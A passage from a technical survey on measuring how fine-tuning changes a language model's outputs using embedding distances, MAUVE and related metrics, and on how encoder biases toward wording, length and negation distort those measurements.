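$$1 - \langle\mu_i,\mu_j\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\|\mu_i\|^2\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\|\mu_j\|^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2$$

In the example, this gives 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09. The self-distances should come from pairs of different responses, because a response has a cosine of 1 with itself. With ten responses per prompt, including the pairs that match a response with itself makes the self-distance 10% too low.

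### The data kernel perspective space

A second method works with the means from the start and can compare many models at once. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024) send each of $m$ queries $r$ times to each of $n$ models and proceed in three steps.

1. Average the embeddings of model $i$'s $r$ responses to query $j$, and make this average the $j$-th row of a matrix $\bar X_i$. Each model becomes one matrix with a row per query.
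2. Compute the distance between every two models, $D_{ii'} = \frac{1}{m}\|\bar X_i - \bar X_{i'}\|_F$, where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.
3. Find a point $z_i$ in a space of few dimensions for each model, so that the distances between points match $D$ as well as possible. This is multidimensional scaling. One version of it minimizes $\sum_{i,i'}\left(\|z_i - z_{i'}\| - D_{ii'}\right)^2$.

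The third step adds nothing for a base model and a single fine-tune, since two points only reproduce the one distance between them. It becomes useful with several fine-tunes. Suppose three fine-tunes all lie at distance 1 from the base model, two of them are 0.2 apart, and the third is nearly 2 away from both. The distances from the base model don't distinguish the three, but the map shows that two changed in almost the same direction and the third in the opposite direction. The map's axes have no fixed meaning, adding a model can move the other points, and any difference that does not fit into the chosen number of dimensions is lost.

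The size of $D$ also depends on the number of queries, $m$. If the embeddings have length 1, no two models can be more than $2/\sqrt{m}$ apart, so the distances shrink toward zero as queries are added. Dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ instead of $m$ would give the root-mean-square distance per query, which does not shrink just because queries are added. The choice of divisor does not affect the layout of a single map, but values of $D$ from query sets of different sizes are not comparable.

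Sampling noise enters through $r$. For one query, the expected squared distance between two models' averaged embeddings is

$$\|\mu_i - \mu_{i'}\|^2 + \frac{\gamma_i + \gamma_{i'}}{r}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the total variance of model $i$'s embedded responses. Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, prove a matching result: the estimated map approaches the true one, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts, if $\gamma$ averaged over the queries becomes negligible relative to $r$. Helm and colleagues nevertheless set $r = 1$ in their experiments and relied on many queries. With one response per query and embeddings of length 1, $D$ equals $\sqrt{2\,\text{SemDist}/m}$, so it ranks pairs of models exactly as semantic distance does and has the same noise floor.

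Even so, a model's position on the maps could reflect its training data. Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 models from a compressed (4-bit) version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, each on 500 question-and-answer pairs. For half of the models, the training data included some questions about politics and government, which stood in for sensitive data. On a map built from ten queries about politics, the two groups separated, and a model's position correlated with the amount of political data in its training (Kendall rank correlation 0.42). On a map built from ten queries about unrelated topics, the groups overlapped and the correlation was 0.08, no more than expected by chance. It took about 50 unrelated queries to classify the models as well as ten political queries did.

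That experiment detects the topic of the training data, not a change of stance. Another of their tests comes closer to measuring stance, although it involved no fine-tuning. They placed one of 550 statements before every prompt to the same compressed Llama model, and treated the model with each statement as a separate model. Half of the statements praised the statistician Ronald Fisher's scientific work and half concerned his support for eugenics. The map was built from answers to 100 questions about Fisher. Its first axis separated the two groups, and the share of "yes" answers to a further question, "Was RA Fisher great?", varied along that axis.

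In a third test, on 58 models that included base models, fine-tunes and merged models, Helm and colleagues predicted each model's toxicity from its nearest neighbor on the map. With enough queries, this worked better than averaging the toxicity of the models directly above and below it in its line of derivation. The map was built from answers to the same kind of prompts that they used to measure toxicity.

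### Equal means, different answers

Semantic distance and the data kernel perspective space both reduce a model's answers to a prompt to their mean. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their method may therefore fail for properties that do not depend on differences between means. A large change in the answers can go undetected if it leaves their mean nearly the same.

Suppose an encoder has three axes, for topic, stance and wording. The base model always gives a neutral answer to a question about a proposal, using one of two wordings with equal probability. The fine-tuned model always uses a single wording, but supports the proposal half the time and opposes it the other half.

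| Model | First answer | Second answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| Fine-tuned model | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

Fine-tuning changed the model from never taking sides to always taking sides, but the distance between the mean embeddings is zero. The semantic distance between the models is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, the same as between two samples from the base model. Collecting more responses would not reveal the change, because the true means are equal.

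The two models' answers spread along different axes but have the same total variance, because the total variance of vectors of length 1 is $1 - \|\mu\|^2$, which depends only on the mean. If the encoder does not fix the length, the amount of spread can differ as well. For example, if the base model's answers were all at (0.8, 0, 0), they would have no spread but the same mean as the fine-tuned model's answers.

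### MAUVE

MAUVE compares whole distributions of embeddings and can detect such a change. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) built it to measure how far machine text is from human text. To measure drift, one would replace the human text with the base model's responses. $P$ and $Q$ denote the two distributions of text.

To avoid infinite KL divergences, MAUVE compares each distribution with a mixture of both, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$. As $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1, the two comparisons trace out a divergence curve:

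$$\left(e^{-c\,D(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right), \quad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

The first coordinate falls when $Q$ contains text that is rare in $P$, and the second falls when $P$ contains text that is rare in $Q$. The constant $c$ only sets the scale. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve. It is 1 if the distributions are equal and close to 0 if they do not overlap, so a higher score means a smaller change.

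Nobody can compute these divergences over all possible texts, so Pillutla and colleagues embed about 5,000 texts from each side with GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. They pool the vectors from both samples and use k-means clustering to divide them into $k$ groups, each around its own center. The share of each sample in each cluster gives two histograms, which replace $P$ and $Q$ in the formula. The default settings are $k = 500$ and $c = 5$.

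If each of the four answers in the table above gets its own cluster, the histograms do not overlap. The divergences are then $-\ln(1-\lambda)$ and $-\ln\lambda$, the curve is $\left((1-\lambda)^5, \lambda^5\right)$, and the area under it is 1/252, or about 0.004. This is the lowest possible MAUVE score, for a change that comparing the means does not detect at all.

Clustering can also miss a change that shifts the mean embedding. In the car ban example, where the encoder coded style as ±1 and stance as ±0.2, reversing the stance moved the mean by 0.24. With two clusters, k-means separates the answers by style, in which they differ most. Tune B, which reversed only the stance, leaves the share of answers in each cluster unchanged and scores 1, the maximum. With four clusters, each answer has its own cluster, and B's score drops to 0.36. Tune A, which reversed only the style, scores 0.08 with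 either two or four clusters.

MAUVE discards differences within a cluster and, after clustering, the distances between clusters. It also pools the texts from all prompts, so it does not record which answer belonged to which prompt. If the clusters separated support from opposition but not one policy from another, a fine-tuned model could swap its positions on two policies without changing the histograms.

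The score also depends on the settings. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, computed MAUVE for one model and one dataset with different numbers of texts and clusters. With one cluster for every ten texts, a common choice, the score was still changing at 5,000 texts. Two MAUVE scores are comparable only if they were computed with the same encoder and the same numbers of texts and clusters.

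### Why MAUVE agreed with human rankings

MAUVE became popular because it ranked text generators much as people did. Pillutla and colleagues sampled text from four sizes of GPT-2, using two sampling methods for each, and asked crowdworkers which of two continuations of a text was more human-like, more interesting and more sensible. The rank correlation between MAUVE and the crowdworkers' ranking of the eight systems was 0.95 for human-like, 0.81 for interesting and 0.86 for sensible.

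Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, asked why MAUVE works. KL divergence splits into a part between clusters and a part within them, just as it does for a judge's labels. MAUVE keeps only the part between clusters, which approximates the whole poorly. The probabilities that the clusters implied for GPT-2's texts even correlated negatively with GPT-2's own probabilities for them. Yet all five divergences the paper tested agreed better with human judgments when computed from clusters than from estimated probabilities of the texts. The choice of divergence mattered much less. The part that clustering discards apparently has little to do with what the crowdworkers were judging.

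To find out what the clusters are sensitive to, Pimentel and colleagues edited 2,500 human-written web texts and measured how far each edit moved them from another 2,500 texts. Deleting every "a", "an" and "the" made almost no difference, and the edited texts still scored closer to human writing than GPT-2 XL's output did. Cutting the texts to a third of their length had a larger effect. Swapping the first halves of different texts, which leaves the sentences intact but destroys the coherence of the whole, also raised the divergence. Shuffling all the words, or deleting all common function words such as "that" and "so", raised it drastically. The clusters are therefore sensitive to syntax, coherence and length, but mostly not to small surface edits.

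A measure of drift should partly ignore small edits, since a fine-tune that only makes a model drop a few articles, such as "a" or "the", has not changed much. But these edits changed either a class of words that carries little meaning or a large part of the text. None of them added or changed just one decisive word, such as "not". Clusters built from general web text did predict whether a restaurant or shop review was positive or negative, at least when there were many clusters, so they reflect attitude to some extent. But a review usually expresses its attitude in many words, while a stance on a policy may depend on one.

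A later paper, *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023), disputes that clustering was the main factor. It kept the embeddings but replaced the clusters with nearest-neighbor estimates or with a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart. Both gave nearly the same ranking of systems as clustering did. Scores computed directly from the models' token probabilities, without embeddings, had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with human judgments. Pimentel and colleagues had compared clustered embeddings with probabilities of raw text, so they changed two things at once. The later experiments changed them separately and make a better case that the embedding mattered most.

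### What the encoder ablations imply

The 2023 experiments by Pillutla and colleagues do not show that a better encoder gives better agreement with people, which we would expect if the embedding mattered most. They replaced GPT-2 with GloVe, which assigns one fixed vector to each word, and represented a text by the average of its words' vectors. They also tried similarity measures that use raw strings instead of learned vectors. For each, they reported the lowest rank correlation with the human judgments within one standard deviation over repeated runs.

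| Representation of the text | Human-like | Interesting | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 embeddings | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.762 |
| Averaged GloVe word vectors | 0.928 | 0.738 | 0.833 |
| Shared three-token sequences | 0.500 | 0.262 | 0.429 |
| Shared subsequences with gaps | 0.286 | 0.214 | 0.214 |

GloVe did at least as well as GPT-2, even though averaging its word vectors discards word order, so "Ban cars, not bicycles" and "Ban bicycles, not cars" have the same embedding. When Pillutla and colleagues shuffled the words of every text, the score based on GPT-2 embeddings changed and the one based on GloVe did not.

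The differences between encoders are also small for a ranking of only eight systems. Swapping two neighbors in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the correlation by 0.024, so GloVe's advantage of 0.071 on the first question equals three swaps. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reused the same human judgments with other encoders and found correlations of 0.976 for ELECTRA, 0.952 for GPT-2 and 0.929 for RoBERTa, each one swap from the next. Kornhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer encoders, and MAUVE's lowest correlation on human-likeness rose only from 0.857 with GPT-2 Large to 0.881 with either OLMo2-1B or Dream-7B.

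These results date from a time when the main question was whether machine text resembled human text at all. Some of GPT-2's output was so repetitive that MAUVE scored it at 0.02, and counts of typical words can detect failures that large. A current chat model and its fine-tune both write fluent, coherent prose, so the differences that made the old benchmark easy are mostly absent. The benchmark also never tested the differences that matter here, such as which side an answer takes. An encoder's success on these rankings is therefore little evidence that it is suitable for measuring drift, and its failures on stance need separate tests. A more direct check is to give the encoder some pairs of responses that differ only in the property of interest and others that differ only in wording, and see which pairs it places further apart.

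The way an encoder condenses a text into one vector also affects the measurement. Standard MAUVE uses GPT-2's internal state at the last token, and it did not detect the damage when Kornhardt and colleagues replaced tokens at the beginning of texts with random ones. This is a concern for safety training because Qi and colleagues found that its effect on token probabilities is concentrated in the first few tokens. The last state would probably reflect a refusal, which usually continues to the end of the response, but MAUVE could miss a change confined to the opening. Averaging the states over all tokens removes this bias, but it again discards the spread around the mean, this time within a single text. MAUVE with averaged states was already close to zero when Kornhardt and colleagues inserted a meaningless token into the texts at a rate of 10%, so it could not distinguish moderate damage from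 severe damage.

Kornhardt and colleagues propose SOL, which represents each text as a cloud of points made up of the states at all its tokens, then compares the two collections of clouds using a form of Wasserstein distance. With GPT-2 Large, SOL's lowest correlation with the human-likeness ranking was 0.881, better than MAUVE's by one swap in the ranking. With Dream-7B, it was 0.952. Dream-7B processes text in both directions, so it is about equally sensitive to changes anywhere in a text.

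In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues tested whether an encoder favors text from its own model family, using news articles by GPT-2 and by Grover, a model trained on news. Grover's articles scored as closer to real news with either model's embeddings, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.97.

### Semantic distance against KL divergence

Oyama and colleagues compared semantic distance with KL divergence, using eight instruction-tuned models from five families and 10,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 instruction set. The models whose names state a size have between 3 and 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten responses to every prompt, and the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turned each response into 384 numbers. They plotted the semantic distance for each pair of models against the KL divergence estimated from log-likelihood vectors and found a positive association, but gave no coefficient.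 When they resampled the prompts, the KL estimates were at least as stable as the semantic distances.

Models that differ more in the probabilities they assign also tend to give answers whose embeddings are farther apart. But the eight models form only 28 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in seven of them. None of the eight is a direct fine-tune of another, and for several reasons the association may not be as strong among small changes to one model.

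First, the correlation between the two measures depends on the range of the distances. Suppose it were 0.9 across different models. Kishino and colleagues found that the median KL divergence between random models was 5.5 times that between a model and its fine-tune. If the spread of the KL values among fine-tunes shrank by the same factor while the scatter around the trend stayed the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.35.

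Different models also differ in nearly everything at once, including length, format, knowledge and stance. Because these differences grow together, two measures will rise together even if they respond to different ones. A single fine-tune may change only one of these properties. In the car ban example, reversing the stance produced 47% as much KL divergence as reversing the style, but only 15% as much movement in the mean embedding. The two measures could therefore rank a set of fine-tunes quite differently if some changed style and others changed stance.

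Finally, uncorrected semantic distance can go down when a model changes, which KL divergence cannot. The base model in the earlier example gives the first of two answers with probability 0.7 and has a distance of 0.42 from itself. One fine-tune raises that probability to 0.8 and another lowers it to 0.6. Their KL divergences from the base model are almost equal, at 0.026 and 0.023 nats, but their semantic distances are 0.38, which is below the noise floor, and 0.46, which is above it. Subtracting the average self-distance gives 0.01 for both.

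## How an embedding's own biases distort the distance

Semantic distance, the data kernel perspective space and MAUVE all depend on which texts the encoder places close together. Encoders learn this mostly by training to match texts on topic and wording. An embedding distance can therefore exaggerate a change of style and understate a change of opinion, and collecting more responses does not correct this.

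### What encoders learn to treat as similar

Developers train most encoders by contrast. Each training example pairs a text $A$ with a text $P$ that should end up close to it. Other texts $N$ serve as negatives, which should end up further away. A common loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(A,P)/\tau}}{e^{s(A,P)/\tau} + \sum_{N} e^{s(A,N)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how strongly the closest negatives dominate the sum.

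*Position* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the pairs to three main kinds of data. Search datasets pair a query with a passage that answers it. Inference datasets pair a sentence with another that follows from it, for example one about a boy jumping on a skateboard with one about a boy doing a skateboarding trick. Similarity datasets contain pairs of sentences that people have scored for how close they are in meaning.

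In a search dataset, an article for a car ban and an article against it can both be good answers to a query about car bans. If the negatives are about other subjects, the encoder can tell them from the right answer by topic alone. Suppose the right passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the query, 31 negatives have 0.3 each, and $\tau$ is 0.05. The loss is then 0.0014, so training has almost nothing to correct. If we added a negative with the same topic but the opposite stance, and its similarity was also 0.8, the loss would be 0.69 and training would push it away from the query. Contradictory pairs from inference datasets can serve as such negatives, and some encoders are trained on them. But Sun, Huang and colleagues find few training examples that depend on a speaker's stance.

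The tests that developers use to rank encoders have the same bias. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the usual scale for human similarity scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two texts on different topics score 0, two that share only a topic score 0.2, two that are roughly equivalent but differ in something important score 0.6, and two that are fully equivalent score 1. No score on this scale represents opposition, so a sentence and its denial get credit for sharing a topic. The best-known collection of encoder tests, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, consists largely of retrieval, classification and clustering tasks and seldom tests stance.

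Sun, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that topic and literal meaning may be enough for search or clustering. Someone looking for material on car bans, for example, probably wants both sides. But these biases become a problem when a researcher uses the same encoder to measure whether a model's position has changed.

### Splitting a similarity into stance and nuisance

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) formalize this problem in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They study online deliberation, in which people write opinions and vote on each other's, and they want two texts to be close if the same person would endorse both. They assume that, for any one topic, stance and values lie in a low-dimensional subspace $S$ of the embedding space, while nuisance features such as wording and style lie in the remaining directions, $S^\perp$. Every embedding $\psi(x)$ is the sum of its part in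 $S$, $\psi_S(x)$, and its part in $S^\perp$, $\psi_\perp(x)$.

Now take a text $a$, a text $p$ that shares its stance, and a text $n$ that opposes it. The cosine margin measures how much closer $a$ is to $p$ than to $n$. For embeddings of length 1, it splits into two terms:

$$\cos(a,p) - \cos(a,n) = \underbrace{\langle \psi_S(a),\, \psi_S(p) - \psi_S(n)\rangle}_{\text{stance}} + \underbrace{\langle \psi_\perp(a),\, \psi_\perp(p) - \psi_\perp(n)\rangle}_{\text{nuisance}}$$

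Cosine similarity adds the stance term and the nuisance term. If both are positive, the encoder ranks the texts correctly, even if nearly all of the margin comes from wording. If the nuisance term is negative and larger in magnitude than the stance term, the encoder places the opposing text closer.

Blair and colleagues give an example in which shared wording raises similarity more than shared opinion does. The original text says that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics. One rewrite reverses the opinion by changing only "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". Another keeps the opinion but rewords it, saying that legislation should stay secular. The encoder sentence-T5-XL gave the reversed text a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the reworded text only 0.82.

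Blair and colleagues did not measure drift, so what follows is an inference from their result. The corrected semantic distance between two models on a prompt is half the squared distance between their mean embeddings, and it splits in the same way:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_{\text{tuned}} - \mu_{\text{base}}\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\|P_S(\mu_{\text{tuned}} - \mu_{\text{base}})\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|P_\perp(\mu_{\text{tuned}} - \mu_{\text{base}})\|^2$$

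Here $P_S$ keeps only the stance part of a vector and $P_\perp$ only the nuisance part. We can't tell from the total how much each part contributed. Suppose a base model always gave the original text above. A fine-tune that always gave the reworded version would be 0.18 from the base model, and one that always gave the opposite opinion would be 0.13 from it, so the first would appear to have changed more.

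The similarity of 0.87 also gives a rough estimate of how much of the vector carries stance. If the edit exactly reversed the stance part and left the nuisance part unchanged, the cosine would be $1 - 2q$, where $q$ is the stance part's share of the vector's squared length, so $q$ would be 6.5%. A rewording that lowered the similarity within the nuisance part from 1 to 0.86, without changing the stance part, would then produce as much distance as a complete reversal of opinion. In the invented encoder from the car ban example, with style at ±1 and stance at ±0.2, the stance part's share was 3.8%.

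### The hard-triplet test

To test more than a single example, Blair and colleagues built 875 triplets in which stance and wording conflict. They took up to 100 participant-written statements from each of 11 datasets and had GPT-4o rewrite each one twice. One rewrite, the match, kept the opinion but changed the vocabulary, while the other, the distractor, kept the vocabulary but reversed the opinion. An encoder gets a triplet right if it places the match closer to the original than the distractor, so guessing would score 50%.

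For comparison, they also used natural triplets from the same 11 datasets. Each consists of a participant's own text and two statements that the participant rated, one more favorably than the other.

| Encoder | Natural triplets, correct (%) | Hard triplets, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2 | 48.3 |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4 | 26.7 |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2 | 6.3 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 | 8.2 |

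BGE-large scored 6.3%, much worse than guessing. It placed the opposite opinion closer in about 94% of cases, so it fairly reliably detects shared wording. Oyama and colleagues computed semantic distance with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a smaller relative of all-mpnet-base-v2. Blair and colleagues did not include all-MiniLM-L6-v2 in this test, but there is little reason to expect it to do much better.

Blair and colleagues conclude that the encoders succeed on natural triplets almost entirely because nuisance happens to correlate with preference. The test supports a somewhat weaker claim, that nuisance outweighs stance when the two conflict as sharply as GPT-4o could make them. The stance term may still contribute when the conflict is milder. The vectors also contain stance information, since a projection learned from participants' votes recovers much of it from sentence-T5-XL without retraining the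 encoder.

How much this distorts a drift measurement depends on how often fine-tuning reverses a stance but keeps the wording. A model that comes to oppose a policy will usually give different arguments, so the nuisance part changes along with the stance and the distance grows. A new refusal should be even easier to detect because it shares few words with the answer it replaces. The hard triplets are more like short or formulaic answers, where the change may be a single "not", or balanced answers that list the same considerations before and after fine-tuning and differ only in the conclusion.

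### Negation and altered facts

Cao tested whether encoders distinguish a sentence from its negation. He began by comparing a headline, which said that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity, with a simple negation and with a paraphrase that people had scored at 0.96 for similarity to the headline. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the headline than the paraphrase was, and the ninth gave both a similarity of 0.95. One of the eight, gte-base, gave the negation a similarity of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

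Cao then repeated the comparison over a dataset of sentence pairs with human scores. He used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, then checked whether the encoder placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence of the pair.

| Human score of the pair | First sentence closer to its own negation (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (unrelated or sharing only a topic) | 99.27 |
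| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly similar) | 51.57 |
| 0.8 to 1 (nearly equivalent) | 22.75 |

These averages over several encoders show that negation affects similarity scores, since a close paraphrase of a sentence usually scores as more similar to it than its negation does. But the negation scores about the same as a sentence that is roughly equivalent except for some important detail. In a drift measurement, a model that began to deny what it used to assert could therefore look like one that had begun to leave out a detail.

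Changing a fact can affect the distance even less. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, collected passages from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises, and had a language model write two versions of each. One version altered a single fact or logical relation, such as replacing a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. The other kept every fact but changed the style, and was usually much longer. For 99.58% of 8,327 test passages, the small encoder F2LLM-v2-80M placed the altered version closer to the original than the restyled version was. Similarity to the original averaged 0.99 for the altered version and 0.83 for the restyled one.

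Part of that gap comes from length, because the faithful rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116. The altered version's advantage in cosine similarity grew as the rewrites became longer relative to the originals. It was 0.22 in the quarter of cases with the most expansion and still 0.12 in the quarter with the least. Even that quarter included rewrites up to 3.56 times as long as the original, so the test does not show what would happen at equal length.

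### Stance that a text only implies

A text can also take a stance without any word as clear as "illegal" or "not". Sun, Huang and colleagues tested encoders on seven datasets about implied meaning, including one on stance and one on the political leaning of news articles. Their baseline represents a text only by the tokens it contains, not by their order or meaning.

| Method | Stance (%) | Political leaning (%) | Average over seven datasets (%) |
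|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.3 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Tokens only | 73.4 | 41.6 | 62.2 |
| Eight conventional encoders | 72.9–76.7 | 47.9–54.4 | 64.8–69.8 |
| Three encoders built from large language models | 75.8–81.1 | 56.8–71.5 | 73.5–75.2 |
| OpenAI's larger encoder | 83.7 | 66.3 | 75.0 |

On stance, the best conventional encoder beat the token baseline by only 3.3 percentage points. The larger encoders did clearly better, by up to 10 points on stance and 30 on political leaning. Sun, Huang and colleagues suggest that encoders do well where the implied meaning correlates with particular words or phrases, and less well where a reader needs context to infer it.

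An embedding model can score well on these tasks even if the distance between its embeddings doesn't reflect stance. Several of the tasks are classification, where a classifier can learn which directions of the embedding help and ignore the rest, while cosine similarity uses all of them. BGE-large scored 76.0% on the stance dataset, but BGE-large-en-v1.5 got only 6.3% of the hard triplets right.

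### Three equal distances with different causes

The evidence so far concerns pairs of texts that researchers constructed or collected. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from fine-tuned models. It compares three methods for getting the language model Qwen3-8B to write more original answers. Two of them, DGRPO and DARLING, fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning. The third, creative priming, leaves the model unchanged and trains a second model to write a short hint for each prompt.

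In the versions discussed here, the training rewards included embedding distance from the original model's answers. Albalak and colleagues measured the results with a different encoder. Their measure, deviation, is the cosine distance from an answer to the nearest of 64 answers by the original model, multiplied by 100.

This deviation increases when a model changes either how it writes or what it says. Albalak and colleagues wanted to reward only changes in what it says, so they measured style directly in addition to using embeddings. One of their measures compares how often two models use common function words such as "the" and "of", which carry little information about topic. It is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two function-word distributions, which is the average of their KL divergences from an equal mixture of both.

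| | Original model | DGRPO | DARLING | Creative priming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding deviation | – | 25.6 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Average length (tokens) | 261 | 23 | 410 | 141 |
| Answers containing a list (%) | 43 | 0.5 | 86 | 8 |
| Function-word divergence | – | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

The three systems changed equally by embedding deviation but differed on the other measures. DGRPO cut answers to less than a tenth of their length, DARLING made them longer and twice as likely to contain a list, and creative priming replaced most of the formatting with long sentences. When asked to name a UFC fighter (a mixed martial artist), the DGRPO and DARLING models named the same man, but DGRPO answered in a single line and DARLING wrote an analysis with bullet points.

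Albalak and colleagues conclude that much of DARLING's deviation is a change of style rather than content. This is plausible, though the style measures do not show how many of the 24.7 points come from each. They show that DARLING's use of function words changed about three times as much as creative priming's, at the same distance from the original model. The training probably contributed, since a model rewarded for embedding distance can get some of that reward by changing its formatting.

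### An encoder trained to ignore style

An encoder that ignored style might solve this problem. Adeola tried to build one by fine-tuning F2LLM-v2-80M on his triplets, with the faithful rewrite as $P$ and the altered copy among the negatives. On a separate dataset of texts rewritten in many styles, the average similarity between versions of the same text rose from 0.79 to 0.96. A drift measure based on the new encoder should therefore react much less to restyling.

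The encoder improved less at tracking facts. It scored the faithful rewrite as more similar in 29.37% of the test triplets, up from 0.42%, so the copy with the wrong fact still scored higher in most of them. The similarity margin did move in the intended direction in 98.5% of triplets.

The fine-tuned encoder also lost some of its ability to tell agreement from contradiction. The average similarity of sentence pairs in which one follows from the other rose from 0.52 to 0.89, while that of contradictory pairs rose from 0.30 to 0.80. The narrower gap alone could reflect a change of scale, but the accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings to sort pairs into entailment, neutral and contradiction also fell from 71% to 53%. Adeola attributes much of this to omissions. His training rewards the encoder for giving high similarity to texts that contain all the same facts, so it penalizes a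 sentence that correctly repeats only part of another.

Making an encoder insensitive to style therefore does not by itself make it sensitive to stance. Adeola's encoder might give a smaller distance for a fine-tune that only adds bullet points. But it might also give too large a distance for a model that has learned to be brief, and too small a distance for one that now contradicts its earlier answers.

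### Length

Fine-tuning often changes the length of answers, and some encoders are very sensitive to length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and computed the average cosine similarity between different comments at each length. Between 10 and 150 words, the average rose from 0.904 to 0.968 with a general-purpose DeBERTa model as the encoder, and from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE-base, a model trained specifically for sentence similarity. With all-mpnet-base-v2, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

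Longer comments lie closer to a direction that all comments share, so their mean embedding has a larger norm, and the average similarity between them is almost exactly the square of that norm. A change in answer length can therefore push the uncorrected semantic distance below the noise floor. Suppose fine-tuning lengthens answers from 10 words to 150, and length affects their BGE embeddings as it did those of the comments. If the two models' mean embeddings point the same way, their inner product is 0.526, so the semantic distance between the models is 0.474. That is less than the base model's distance from itself, which is 0.548. Subtracting the average of the two models' self-distances leaves 0.006, so the correction removes most of this effect. Answers to a single prompt are more alike than random comments, so the real numbers would differ.

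Liu and Shu show how much text length can distort a study of change over time. An earlier paper by Liu had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed far less. The conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, so that only the length still depended on who wrote the original, when, and on what subject. The random comments reproduced 81% of the reported difference between the two groups.

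They recommend sorting texts into five groups by length, measuring similarity within each group and averaging the results. With that correction, the difference between conservatives and liberals was no longer statistically significant under any of the three encoders. To measure drift, one could likewise compare only answers of similar length, but this fails if the lengths hardly overlap, as with the 23-token answers from DGRPO.

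Liu and Shu warn against a popular alternative, which is to subtract the average embedding of all texts from each text's embedding and rescale the results to length 1. After this centering, DeBERTa's average similarity was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150, so similarity still depended on length, but in a different way. On data from a well-known experiment about writing with AI, centering with rescaling reversed a real effect.

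Not everyone blames length itself. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that embeddings crowd together mainly because an encoder has to average sentences with different meanings into one vector. Take $k$ sentence embeddings of length 1 whose average cosine distance from one another is $C_{\text{pair}}$. Gao and colleagues prove that the average distance from the sentences to their rescaled mean is

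$$C_{\text{mean}} = 1 - \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

For ten sentences, this distance is 0.2 when $C_{\text{pair}} = 0.4$ and 0.05 when $C_{\text{pair}} = 0.1$, so a long text that keeps to one point loses little. Real encoders process the whole text rather than averaging separate sentences, but Gao and colleagues found that the relation held approximately for BGE-large (rank correlation 0.88). Liu and Shu's truncation test does not distinguish between the two explanations, because the first 150 words of a comment usually contain more varied material than the first ten.

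Averaging is a serious problem for detecting stance whichever explanation is right. Suppose a ten-sentence answer contains one sentence of opinion, and a fine-tune reverses it as in the "illegal" example, where the distance between the two versions was 0.13. If the ten sentences are varied, with $C_{\text{pair}} = 0.4$, the reversal moves their average by only about 0.002, and a few changed transitions elsewhere could easily move it further.

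*An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no serious length bias in the one encoder it tested. Across 4,410 texts, no coordinate of the embedding correlated with relative length strongly enough to change cosine similarity much, and the principal components showed no strong pattern either. Many weak correlations could still add up, but the finding fits the nearly flat result for all-mpnet-base-v2. Length bias varies a great deal between encoders, so researchers have to test the one they use. An encoder with little length bias can also handle stance poorly, as all-mpnet-base-v2 did when it got only 8.2% of the hard triplets right.

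### The value signal in generic embeddings

Ordinary embeddings carry some information about values. Blair and colleagues compared each participant's text with every statement the participant had voted on, and sorted these pairs into fifths by cosine similarity. For all four encoders, the share of statements that participants approved rose with each step up in similarity, and was about 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar.

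This signal may come from stance itself, or from people with the same stance using the same words. The difference hardly matters for predicting votes as long as wording and stance stay correlated, but fine-tuning can break that correlation. For example, training a model on a new house style changes its wording and may leave all its opinions unchanged.

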